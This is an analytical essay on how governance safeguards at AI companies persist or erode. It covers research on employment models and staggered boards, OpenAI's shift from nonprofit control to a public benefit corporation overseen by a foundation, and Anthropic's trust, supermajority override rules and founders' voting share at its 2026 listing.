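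Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001), in *Labor Pains*, classified firms by what tied employees to them, how managers coordinated work and how they chose recruits. The 36 possible combinations clustered into five models. In a "commitment" firm, employees stayed because they felt a family-like attachment to the firm, colleagues oversaw one another's work, and managers hired for cultural fit. In a "star" firm, managers recruited elite talent, offered challenging work and gave people considerable freedom.

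Baron and colleagues used annual data on more than 100 firms from 1991 to 1995 and found that more employees left when a firm changed its model. The departures seemed concentrated among the most senior staff, and higher turnover then hurt the firm's performance.

A later study, *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006), analysed failures among 154 firms, following them until June 2001. Changing the employment model raised the risk of failure, but replacing a founder with an outside chief executive made no appreciable difference. Among the 42 firms that went public during the study, both changes were associated with slower growth in market value. *When (Organizational) Change Hurts*, a summary of the research by Hsu, Baron and colleagues, reports that firms that changed their model had three times the risk of failure.

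Some of these firms may have changed because they were already in trouble. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007) reported that investors sometimes pushed start-ups into tighter controls when cash ran short, and a cash shortage can itself cause a start-up to fail. The studies also measured ideas about employment, not voting rights. They are still relevant to governance because a legally simple change can harm a company if employees joined on the understanding that it would never happen. The risk is especially serious for a company that depends on a few hundred scarce researchers.

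Founders' influence may not fade as a company ages. *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention* (2026) used United States Census records and looked especially at founders who died prematurely, because the firm's difficulties are less likely to have caused those exits. Employee turnover rose after a founder left, and rose more in older and larger start-ups.

### How stockholders removed staggered boards

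The best counterexample to this persistence is the decline of staggered boards at America's largest companies. *Thirty Years of Change* (Guernsey, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used machine learning and manual checks to identify staggered boards at nearly all American public companies between 1991 and 2020. In the table, the S&P 500 is an index of about 500 large companies, and the S&P 1500 adds medium-sized and smaller ones.

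| Group of companies | Staggered boards, early 1990s | Staggered boards, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 60% | 12% |
| S&P 1500 | 58% | 31% |
| Public companies outside the S&P 1500 | 42% | 52% |

Companies typically removed a staggered board after stockholders passed a non-binding proposal asking them to. Min (2018), in *Shareholder Voice in Corporate Charter Amendments*, describes how this happened at Raytheon, the defence company. Its stockholders passed such a proposal in 2004. They could not amend the charter themselves, but the following year management proposed an amendment and a majority approved it.

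Directors respond to these requests because the stockholders making them also vote on whether directors keep their seats. Pressure also became easier to organise. Guernsey and colleagues point to increased hedge fund activity and the growth of index funds, which cannot sell their shares in a badly governed company and so have to press for changes. The Shareholder Rights Project at Harvard Law School campaigned for many S&P 500 companies to drop their staggered boards. Guernsey and colleagues caution that they cannot show any of these trends caused the decline.

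Younger companies were also more likely to have a staggered board. Between 2011 and 2020, 73% of the youngest public companies had one, compared with 33% of the most mature. Field and Lowry (2017), in *Contrasts in governance*, found that the share of companies going public with a staggered board had risen from 40% in 1990 to nearly 80%. The campaign changed large, established companies but did not stop founders and their lawyers from choosing staggered boards at the start.

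A stockholder proposal would be much less effective against a founder who holds most of the votes. If the founder has 53% of the votes, a proposal backed by every other stockholder gets 47% and fails. Even if it passed, directors who owe their seats to the founder could safely ignore it. The founder also has more to lose than a director does. A director who accepts annual elections at a well-run company will probably win them, whereas a founder who gives up extra votes may lose control permanently. Under Bebchuk and Roe's condition, a controller refuses that kind of change.

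Multi-class shares have become more common over roughly the same period. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2025 Corporate Governance Practices and Trends in Silicon Valley*, the proportion of 150 large Silicon Valley companies with two classes of voting stock rose from 2.9% in 2011 to 30.4% in 2024, then fell to 27.3% in 2025.

Outside stockholders may soon lose one of the tools they used against staggered boards. Rule 14a-8, a federal regulation, requires listed companies to include qualifying stockholder proposals in their voting materials. In September 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed to abolish it. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) argues that the rule exceeds the agency's legal powers. The proposal would leave the matter to state law and companies' own documents. In December, McRitchie's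 *Lobby Day* (2026) set out arguments for opponents to take to Congress.

### Companies that raise money every year

Most of these figures describe listed companies, which may go years without needing new capital. A private AI company may raise money every year, and a funding round often creates a new series of preferred stock, which the company usually has to amend its charter to issue. At that point, lawyers are already redrafting the charter and the main investors are already negotiating. A low rate of amendment among listed companies is therefore weak evidence of how often a private AI company could change its governance.

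Some terms are harder to change than others, even with frequent redrafting. New investors can ask a company to weaken a safeguard, but if a trust holds a veto, they also have to persuade the trustees. The result depends partly on who needs the deal more. Investors competing for a place in an oversubscribed round have little leverage, but a company about to run out of money for computing may accept almost anything. Some of the Stanford start-ups likewise changed their models in a cash crunch. Each round can also give consent rights to new holders, so a reform that needs two signatures this year may need five in three years.

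The samples become more relevant once an AI company lists its shares, and Cooley's figures on multi-class companies are then a better guide than those of Johnson and colleagues, who excluded such companies. Even so, someone who controls a frontier AI company may value that control much more than the managers of an ordinary listed company value theirs, and would then resist reform harder than these averages suggest. Trustees with a veto might resist just as hard, but these studies of American companies offer almost no evidence about that because so few companies have had such trustees.

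## Nonprofit control at OpenAI from 2015 to 2026

OpenAI began as a charity with no stockholders. It restructured in 2019 and again in 2025, and abandoned another restructuring plan in between. It is now a public benefit corporation (PBC), and a charity appoints its directors. In June 2026 it took a first step towards a stock market listing. Some of its early terms survived these changes and others did not, so OpenAI is a useful case for studying what keeps a founding arrangement in place.

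### A charity run by its own directors

OpenAI filed its charter in Delaware on 8 December 2015. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's registry of charities, includes that charter and the early bylaws. The charter ruled out private gain and irrevocably dedicated the corporation's property to charitable purposes. It also committed OpenAI to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", wording that left room for almost any policy.

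Under the bylaws, the sitting directors were the corporation's only members. They alone could elect or remove directors and amend the bylaws, so they could rewrite most of the structure whenever they agreed. The three directors listed in 2017 were Christopher Clark, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who is now OpenAI's chief executive. Two of them could in principle have removed the third. The main outside check was charity law, which state attorneys general enforce.

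In 2018 OpenAI published the OpenAI Charter, which is a policy statement, not a legal charter. It states OpenAI's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. It also includes a "stop-and-assist" promise that if a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. Because the promise was never part of OpenAI's legal charter, the board could have dropped it without anyone's consent.

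### The capped-profit company of 2019

By 2018, the board had concluded that donations would never pay for the computing power OpenAI needed. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, says that GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1 had two years earlier. To raise the money, the board created a for-profit company under the nonprofit in 2019 and let investors and employees hold stakes in it.

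The company capped what each holder could earn. An investor who put in $10 million under a cap of 100 times the investment could receive at most $1 billion, and any further profit on that stake would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit also received a capped stake of its own in return for transferring some of its assets to the new company.

The nonprofit's board also managed the business directly. OpenAI warned investors that its duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit, and that it might never make one. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", and Microsoft, the largest outside investor, had no rights to them.

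Most of the terms that people now think of as OpenAI's founding safeguards therefore date from 2019, more than three years after it was founded. The board's Safety and Security Committee came later still. When OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024, a few months after the board had dismissed and then reinstated Altman, the committee could only make recommendations and Altman was a member. That September, the board set out wider powers for the committee in a resolution that OpenAI has not published.

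### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the for-profit company into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would run the business by itself. The nonprofit would have become a minority stockholder with a staff working on health care, education and science.

Investors were the main source of pressure. OpenAI told California that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because it could not offer them ordinary shares. Those who did invest had made their money conditional on near-term changes to its structure. The nonprofit's directors had the power to agree to most of what these investors wanted.

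They could not do so entirely alone. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October 2024 after news of the restructuring emerged. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) explains that the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity". Jennings hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Campaigners, including former OpenAI employees, urged both to intervene.

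On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general, while OpenAI's letter also mentions its own deliberations and talks with civic leaders. Defending against a takeover may have been another motive. The Financial Times had reported in February that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, which could help fend off an unsolicited bid from Musk. Outsiders cannot tell how much each factor influenced the decision.

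The reversal is good evidence that the period was a critical juncture in Capoccia and Kelemen's sense, because the board publicly adopted one option and then rejected it. It is also evidence that the choice of legal form in 2015 mattered. If OpenAI had started as a PBC, only its stockholders could have enforced its public purpose, and they were the people asking for the change.

Not For Private Gain, a group of former employees and advocates, objected a week later that the revised plan was still inadequate. PBC directors would have to balance the mission against stockholders' interests, whereas the existing company put the mission first. A nonprofit that only chose the directors would have less control than one that managed the business. The attorneys general would also lose authority, since theirs extended only as far as the nonprofit's.

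### What the attorneys general obtained

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI completed its recapitalization, a reorganization of its ownership. The business became OpenAI Group PBC and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware did not object, in exchange for commitments set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and a parallel Delaware statement. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions.

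The foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N common stock, which gives it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors. It can also remove them. Under the PBC's charter, other stockholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

The foundation also held 26% of the ordinary equity at the time of the recapitalization. If every share carries one vote and the foundation opposes removing a director, about 90% of the remaining shares must support the removal (66.7 out of 74). If new share issues dilute the foundation to 15%, the figure falls to 78%. Even if a removal succeeded, the foundation would appoint the replacement, so stockholders could remove directors but not choose their successors.

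**Vetoes.** The PBC needs the foundation's written approval to do any of the following:

- change its governance guidelines
- change its stated mission
- sell the company or material assets
- issue more Class N stock
- create other shares that vote on directors, with an exception for some issues of Class B stock
- amend its charter or bylaws in a way that singles out the Class N holder for harm

The last veto expressly covers changes made through a merger, which Delaware's automatic class vote does not.

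**Safety decisions.** On most matters, the directors have a PBC's usual duty to balance interests. On safety and security issues, the PBC's charter requires them to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. This rule is much stricter than ordinary PBC law, but when it applies depends on what counts as a safety or security issue. Under the memorandum, these issues include everything the Safety and Security Committee does in that role. They do not clearly include lobbying, for example, where commercial interests and the mission may also conflict.

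**Halting releases.** The committee belongs to the foundation, not the PBC. It can require the company to reduce a risk, including by halting a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. A contract between the foundation and the PBC is meant to give the committee an effective right of approval over safety decisions. OpenAI must send the contract to California's attorney general but has not made it public.

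**Nonprofit-only directors.** The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the PBC's. He may observe every PBC board meeting and receives the information its directors regularly get. Within a year, at least one more director had to serve only on the foundation's board. Delaware's document calls for two such directors in total, including Kolter, while California's refers to "at least one current" nonprofit director in addition to him.

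The OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board in September 2026, a few weeks before the deadline. He joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer at the PBC. His appointment meets Delaware's condition, but it doesn't meet California's if "current" meant someone already on the board in 2025. The difference matters in practice because appointing a new director let everyone who sat on both boards keep both seats.

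The other commitments mostly concern independence and disclosure. A majority of PBC directors must be independent in the PBC board's judgment, and only independent directors may sit on its audit, pay and nominating committees. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training in their separate duties. The PBC must publish a yearly report on its mission, adopt the OpenAI Charter as its principles, and give the foundation the staff and technology it reasonably needs at no charge. OpenAI also agreed to keep its headquarters in California, use the charity's assets for its charitable purposes, continue its work on risks to teenagers, and meet regularly with the attorney general's office.

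If the foundation plans to approve a change of control, a new mission for the PBC or weaker Class N rights, it must notify the attorneys general in advance. California requires at least 21 days' notice and can hire experts to review the proposal at the foundation's expense. The notice requirement does not let an attorney general veto the change, so one who objected would have to persuade the foundation to drop it or challenge it under charity law.

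OpenAI made one important change that was not among these concessions. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* reports testimony by the law professor David Schizer that dismissing the chief executive now requires the votes of two-thirds of the PBC's nonemployee directors. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. Slightly more than a third of those directors can therefore keep a chief executive in office. The foundation could replace the directors who refuse, which would normally take only a majority of its own board.

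### Which founding terms survived

The table follows the main terms of 2015 to 2019, along with the reservation of AGI to the nonprofit.

| Term and year | What happened to it | Year of change | Whose consent mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property dedicated to charity (2015) | Survived, though the main asset is now stock | None | The attorneys general, who can enforce it |
| Directors choose their successors (2015) | Survived at the foundation | None | The nonprofit's board |
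| Aim to open-source technology "when applicable" (2015) | Disappeared from the mission statement | By 2024 | The nonprofit's board |
| Stop-and-assist promise (2018) | Survived as policy, still outside the legal charter | None | The attorneys general, who made the PBC adopt it |
| Nonprofit manages the business (2019) | Weakened to choosing directors, approving safety decisions and vetoing listed changes | 2025 | The nonprofit's board and the attorneys general |
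| Mission comes before profit in every decision (2019) | Weakened to safety and security decisions | 2025 | The nonprofit's board and the attorneys general |
| Profit cap (2019) | Disappeared | 2025 | The nonprofit's board, under pressure from investors |
| AGI reserved for the nonprofit (by 2023) | Disappeared | 2025 | The nonprofit's board and Microsoft |

Terms that the nonprofit's board could give up by itself were the least likely to survive. The attorneys general could have objected to the loss of the profit cap too, but they asked for a deal financially fair to the nonprofit and did not insist on keeping the cap.

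The wording of the mission has also changed. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) tracked the versions in OpenAI's tax filings and found that the 2024 version was a single sentence that did not mention safety. A tax filing is not a charter, so the new wording did not alter the directors' legal duties. But the people who controlled the nonprofit chose it, and they did not need outside approval.

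### What the nonprofit gave up with the profit cap

The nonprofit exchanged a claim on extreme success for a larger share of ordinary success. Let *C* be the most that all the capped holders could ever have received, and *V* the total value the company eventually produces. Ignoring the nonprofit's own small capped stake, which news reports put at about 2% in 2023:

- under the old terms, the nonprofit received nothing until *V* passed *C*, and then *V − C*
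- under the new terms, it receives 26% of *V*, before any dilution

The old and new terms give the nonprofit the same amount when *V − C = 0.26V*, or when *V* is about 1.35 times *C*. If *C* were $1 trillion and the company turned out to be worth $500 billion, the nonprofit would have about $10 billion from its 2% stake under the old terms and $130 billion under the new ones. If the company were instead worth $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have roughly $4 trillion under the old terms and $1.3 trillion under the new ones.

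The foundation also received a warrant, a right to acquire more shares later, which narrows the gap somewhat. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the warrant pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes New York Times figures from a tax filing, which value the foundation's equity at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025 and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion. Outsiders can't make a full comparison because OpenAI had not disclosed the details of the caps or the full terms of the warrant when it completed the deal.

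The old terms would have mattered most if the technology became extraordinarily valuable, which is the scenario that founders of an AGI company say they are planning for. The cap would then have limited how much wealth, and the influence that comes with it, investors and employees could draw from the company. Without it, their gains grow in proportion to the company's value.

The new terms also give the foundation a financial reason to trade control for a higher share price. Its stake is so large that a change that added $50 billion to OpenAI's value would give it about $13 billion more for grants. Its directors would not receive that money personally, but they could sincerely believe that it would do more good than a veto. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant in particular could push the safety committee to favour speed when caution would serve the public better.

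### Whether the mission is still in control

OpenAI maintains that the recapitalization sacrificed nothing essential. Taylor (2025), the board's chair, stated in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit "remains in control of the for-profit" and that the company's commercial success will fund the nonprofit's work. On this view, the recapitalization gave investors shares they could understand and did not change who had the power to choose the board. OpenAI had also argued to California that the old structure itself endangered the mission, because a company that could not raise money would fall behind rivals with no charitable duty.

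Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had asked the attorneys general to reject the plan. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted its co-president, Robert Weissman, calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. In its letter, the group cited OpenAI's lobbying against state regulation and its appointment of a senior BlackRock executive to the nonprofit's board as signs that the charity already served the company.

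Weissman's claim is too strong, both factually and legally. The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in 2023, though it soon took him back, and Kolter testified in 2026 that his committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. Legally, a body that can replace every director has more formal authority than most controlling stockholders.

Not For Private Gain argues more carefully that the outcome is contrary to the charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan. It regards the approval right over safety decisions as the most important gain. Its main concern is that nearly the same people sit on the boards of the foundation and the PBC. A foundation director who also runs the PBC has to judge, on behalf of humanity, whether the PBC's directors are doing a good job. The foundation's power to hire and fire PBC directors means very little if the people exercising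 it are loyal mainly to the PBC.

OpenAI listed eight foundation directors before the 2026 appointments. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY joined both the foundation and PBC boards in July. With Christiano, the foundation has eleven directors, nine of whom also sit on the PBC's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI companies in general, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His appointment gives the foundation's board an independent critic, but he and Kolter would need votes from four of the nine directors who sit on both boards for the majority required to remove a PBC director.

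The foundation also seems short of people to check what the company tells it. Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed the 20 concessions in early September, before Christiano joined. It rated five as met and eight more as presumably met, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It rated five as doubtful, including the services the PBC must provide, and two were not yet due. It found no sign of foundation staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC, and the foundation still had no chief executive. It also noted that Vélez and Vince both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain campaigns on this issue, but much of the uncertainty in its review comes from OpenAI's choice not to publish the relevant agreements.

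OpenAI is therefore right about who holds the legal rights, but its critics have the stronger argument about independence. The mission is best protected on safety and security. On other issues, the PBC's board decides how to weigh the competing interests, as The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* notes.

### Whether the foundation's powers would survive a listing

In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidential paperwork with the Securities and Exchange Commission for a stock market listing. The company said in a statement that it had not decided on timing and thought a listing "may be a while" because some of its plans would be easier as a private company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). The filing came weeks after a court dismissed Musk's lawsuit against the restructuring. Press reports since then have pointed to a possible listing in 2027.

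Selling shares to the public would not by itself end the foundation's control. Under the California memorandum, the foundation keeps its powers as long as it holds the Class N stock, which a sale of ordinary shares would not transfer. Stock exchange rules need not end that control either, because the foundation's sole power to appoint directors should make OpenAI a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules.

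The foundation could still give up its powers. OpenAI cannot withdraw from the memorandum without California's agreement, but the memorandum lets the foundation's board relinquish the Class N stock if it gives notice. Bankers or large investors might ask it to do that, or to accept narrower rights, in exchange for a higher valuation. The attorneys general would then have a few weeks to respond before the foundation gave its consent.

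The safety committee's right of approval looks more fragile, because it rests on a contract between two organisations with mostly the same directors. They could agree to amend the contract, although they would have to tell the attorneys general about any material change. In its September review, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that both this right and the Class N powers would survive a listing. Outsiders will not know the proposed terms until OpenAI publishes a prospectus.

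Another reason to expect the Class N stock to last is that it suits the people already running the company. It makes a hostile takeover nearly impossible and stops dissatisfied stockholders from electing their own directors, and these advantages have little to do with the mission.

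## Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic, like OpenAI, lets people with no financial stake in the company choose most of its directors. At Anthropic these people are the trustees of a private trust, which was planned in the company's first year. No regulator supervises them the way attorneys general supervise a charity. When Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, it also gave seven of its founders a majority of the votes on most other matters.

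### Why the trust came two years after the founding

Anthropic explains in a footnote to its account of the trust that an earlier version, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, appeared in the documents for its Series A funding round in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so the company used the time until then to improve the legal design and look for suitable people. Anthropic created the trust's shares in 2023, at the close of its Series C. Investors in later rounds could therefore know that such a body was coming, which probably made it easier to introduce.

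The founders did not think PBC status was enough, because it still leaves directors answerable only to stockholders. Anthropic argues that this gap is especially serious for AI, because AI's largest effects may fall on people who never deal with the company and so cannot bargain with it. The trust makes most of the directors answerable to people whose job is to consider those effects.

Anthropic delayed giving the trust its full powers because it reasoned that a young company often works best with few people to consult, but needs more checks as its technology affects more of society. The gradual start also left time to correct mistakes in an untested design.

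### What the trustees can do

The trust's power comes from its Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove some directors. According to Morley and colleagues, it could at first elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. AI Lab Watch's analysis of the charter, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, dates the second seat to July 2024 and the third to November 2024. The board has since grown to seven, and the trust now elects four.

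Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Because terms last a year, trustees can drop a colleague by not re-electing them. Trustees must consult the company on appointments but do not have to follow its views.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They therefore act mainly through the directors they choose. An agreement with the company lets them request any information or resources they reasonably need, but the company can refuse some requests, for example to protect customers' confidential information.

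The company must also warn the trust before it takes certain major steps. The 2024 charter required five calendar days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half the votes. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the company must also give notice before it transfers a sufficiently capable model. That could alert the trustees if a chief executive planned to hand a model to an outside ally, but perhaps not if the executive secretly used it inside the company. The notice requirement doesn't let trustees block a step they object to, so they have to rely on their directors to act, or replace them.

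### The stockholder vote that could change the trust

Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent and that the required majorities would grow, but it did not give the figures. The charter, which AI Lab Watch obtained from Delaware, raises one threshold from 75% to 85% of the general votes, excluding any votes attached to the Class T stock. The rise was due in November 2025, a year after the trust gained the right to its third seat.

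The charter also set out a second route, which required three groups of stockholders to agree separately.

| Route | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One combined vote | 75% of general votes | 85% of general votes |
| Three separate votes: founders' voting common stock | Majority | 75% |
| Three separate votes: Series A preferred stock | Majority | 50% |
| Three separate votes: other voting preferred stock | Majority | 75% |

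The second route could be much easier. Suppose the founders held 30% of the general votes, employees 10%, Series A investors 10% and other preferred investors 50%. Before November 2025, winning the three separate majorities would have required only slightly more than 45% of all votes. Afterwards, the route would have required 65%, still well short of 85%. The founders could block this route, but employees who held common stock would have had no say.

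By either route, at least 75% of the board also had to approve a charter amendment that changed the trust's rights. On a board of five, that meant four directors, including at least two of the trust's three. On a board of seven, it would mean six, including at least three of the trust's four.

This board requirement is hard to reconcile with a failsafe that works without the trustees. AI Lab Watch also found a clause that seemed to stop Anthropic from weakening the trust's rights while the Class T stock existed, though its author doubted that reading. The post by loops similarly concluded that, under the charter as amended in September 2026, stockholders could convert the Class T stock into ordinary shares only with the trust's consent, so any power to override the trustees had to be in the trust agreement. That is plausible, because the trust agreement could let stockholders change who controls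 the Class T stock without changing the stock's rights.

The 75% and 85% figures are therefore accurate for the 2024 charter, but meeting those thresholds alone may not have been enough to override the trustees. Morley and colleagues wrote that the charter, the trust agreement and the related contracts all used the same amendment rules, which suggests that the trust agreement had the same thresholds. Outsiders could not check this because neither Anthropic nor the trust had published the agreement by 7 October 2026. On that date, loops called for its release and suggested that it might come out during the listing.

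### Late appointments and empty seats

The trust has been slow to use its rights. AI Lab Watch noted that the trust had planned to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the choice of Jay Kreps until May 2024.

The trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board in November 2024, but its directors cannot have formed a majority before April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. The trust's other directors were Kreps, Reed Hastings (a co-founder of Netflix) and, apparently, Chris Liddell (a former White House official). Anthropic did not announce who had appointed Liddell, but loops inferred by elimination that the trust had. Kreps resigned in May, so the majority lasted little more than five weeks.

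In early October the trust still had not replaced Kreps, which left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders. The charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. So for more than four months, Amodei's side would have won a tied vote on most matters. The trustees had the legal right to prevent this by filling the seat.

The trust's membership has also changed quickly. Of the five original trustees, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, was still serving in October 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined, but Lichtenberg did not list him among the trustees nine months later. By then one of the five seats was empty, and Shah's colleagues were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former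 chair of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Stubbs had just joined.

Trustees who serve briefly have little time to learn how the company works, and frequent appointments give its executives more chances to influence who joins.

### How the listing gave the founders a majority

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its stockholders to approve a special class of shares for its founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The board had to approve the charter amendment first. The trust's directors held half the filled seats at the time, and Amodei's obvious conflict of interest should have stopped him from breaking a tie. The trust's directors could therefore probably have blocked the change by voting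 together against it.

Five classes of common stock resulted.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but no more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of general votes | None |
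| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The trust, which holds the only share | Election and removal of a majority of the board | None |

The founders hold the Class F share through a limited liability company, the Founder LLC. A majority of its seven members decides how to vote the share, so four people can control 50.1% of the general votes. If no majority agrees, the votes follow the split among Class A stockholders. Issuing more stock does not dilute the founders' 50.1%. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reported that the filing does not include Mann among the seven members, although Anthropic considers it fair to call him a co-founder.

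Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a repost of a Reuters story about an early copy of the filing, reports that Anthropic justified the arrangement by describing the seven as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The company also warned investors that its decisions might conflict with their financial interests. Because the seven share control, Amodei at least needs three allies to use it.

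The founders' voting power is far larger than their financial stake. Lichtenberg reported that each holds about 240 million Class A shares and that 846.8 million shares amount to about 5% of the company. By those figures, the seven founders together own roughly a tenth. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company.

Under Bebchuk and Roe's condition, founders with a tenth of the stock would gain financially from giving up control only if the change raised the company's value by more than ten times the private benefits they would lose. If the pledge left them with 2%, the increase would have to be more than fifty times those benefits. Giving away their stock reduces the founders' incentive to put profit ahead of the public, but it also reduces what they would gain by giving up control. The effect is weaker if they care how much money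 their chosen charities receive.

The Class F share lapses if the Founder LLC has fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days, so when only three remain, two of them could control a majority of the votes. A founder can lose membership by leaving the company, dying, selling too many shares or being dismissed for cause. Ya Libnan describes the minimum as applying to co-founders "or their successors". If the founders can choose successors, their voting control could last much longer than their own careers.

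KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that after the founders' control ends, Anthropic's board will be staggered, with directors in three groups serving three-year terms. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust's relative influence would then grow. If someone with no commitment to the mission gained control of the Class T stock, directors would still have to follow the charter's public-benefit provisions.

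### When employees get a vote

Anthropic created the Class E stock to give employees a vote on a few matters without a general say in the company. Popular AI calls these "specified protections". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

A vote of employees could matter if the trustees appointed someone the founders opposed, or refused to remove someone the founders wanted gone. The founders could not win the vote alone, but they could win it with the support of people they employ. The strength of the safeguard would depend on who can call the vote, how large a majority it requires and whether the ballot is secret.

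Employees might be a check on the founders. Many of them understand the technology, and some may have joined because of the company's mission. But they depend on its executives for their jobs and may own stock that would lose value in a public fight. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave unless he returned. If Anthropic's employees were as loyal, an employee vote would do little to protect a trustee who had opposed the founders.

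### Who could remove whom

Since the listing, Anthropic has closely resembled the hypothetical seven-seat company described earlier. The trust elects four directors, while the founders can elect the other three and control most general votes. Unlike the hypothetical company, Anthropic defines the trust's right as electing a majority of the authorised board seats, so the founders should not be able to outnumber the trust's directors by adding seats.

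Only the board could dismiss Amodei, before and after the listing. With all seven seats filled, the trust's four directors could do so alone. In early October, however, one of the trust's seats was empty. If all six directors had voted with the side that elected them, the vote would have tied three to three and the motion would have failed. If Amodei had stayed away because of his conflict of interest, it would have passed three to two. The trustees could also have filled the empty seat before the vote.

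As in the hypothetical company, the founders could not use their votes to block a dismissal, but Amodei could keep his board seat afterwards. If the board dismissed him without cause, he could apparently also remain in the Founder LLC and help choose three of the directors who would supervise his successor.

Before the listing, only the trustees could ordinarily replace a trustee, by electing someone else when the term ended. The company and some long-standing stockholders could enforce the trust, but normally only by asking a court to make the trustees follow its terms, not by telling them whom to appoint. The trustees still choose their successors, but if Mowshowitz is right, the founders and employees can now overrule them.

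Abolishing the trust is harder. Before the listing, it would have required one of the two supermajority routes and whatever else the trust agreement and the board rule demanded. The founders cannot now abolish the trust alone by amending the charter, because the trust could block the amendment through its directors or its class vote.

Outside investors can't abolish the trust without the founders either. Class A stockholders have at most 49.9% of the general votes, so the founders can veto anything that requires at least a majority of those votes. Before the listing, investors might have been able to use the failsafe over the objections of both the trustees and the founders. If the 85% rule still applied to the founders, they would need a further 34.9 percentage points to abolish the trust, or about 70% of all Class A votes, and they already own some Class A stock.

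### Whether the trust is powerless

AI Lab Watch first questioned whether the trust might be powerless, arguing that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. It later read the charter and found no major problem, but its main concerns remained because it still could not see the trust agreement.

Anthropic's trust can elect four of the company's seven directors. Those directors can dismiss the chief executive, and the founders cannot remove them without cause through an ordinary stockholder vote, so "powerless" is too strong a description of the trust. The better criticism is that the trust's appointees have rarely held a majority on the board, and that insiders may be able to override its formal authority.

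Anthropic and the trust's designers defend letting a supermajority of stockholders override the trust. The company argued in 2023 that few people get a structure like this right on the first attempt, and called the trust an experiment it was not yet ready to recommend to others. Morley and colleagues describe the supermajority provision as protection against the trustees, who might otherwise use their power badly with nobody able to correct them.

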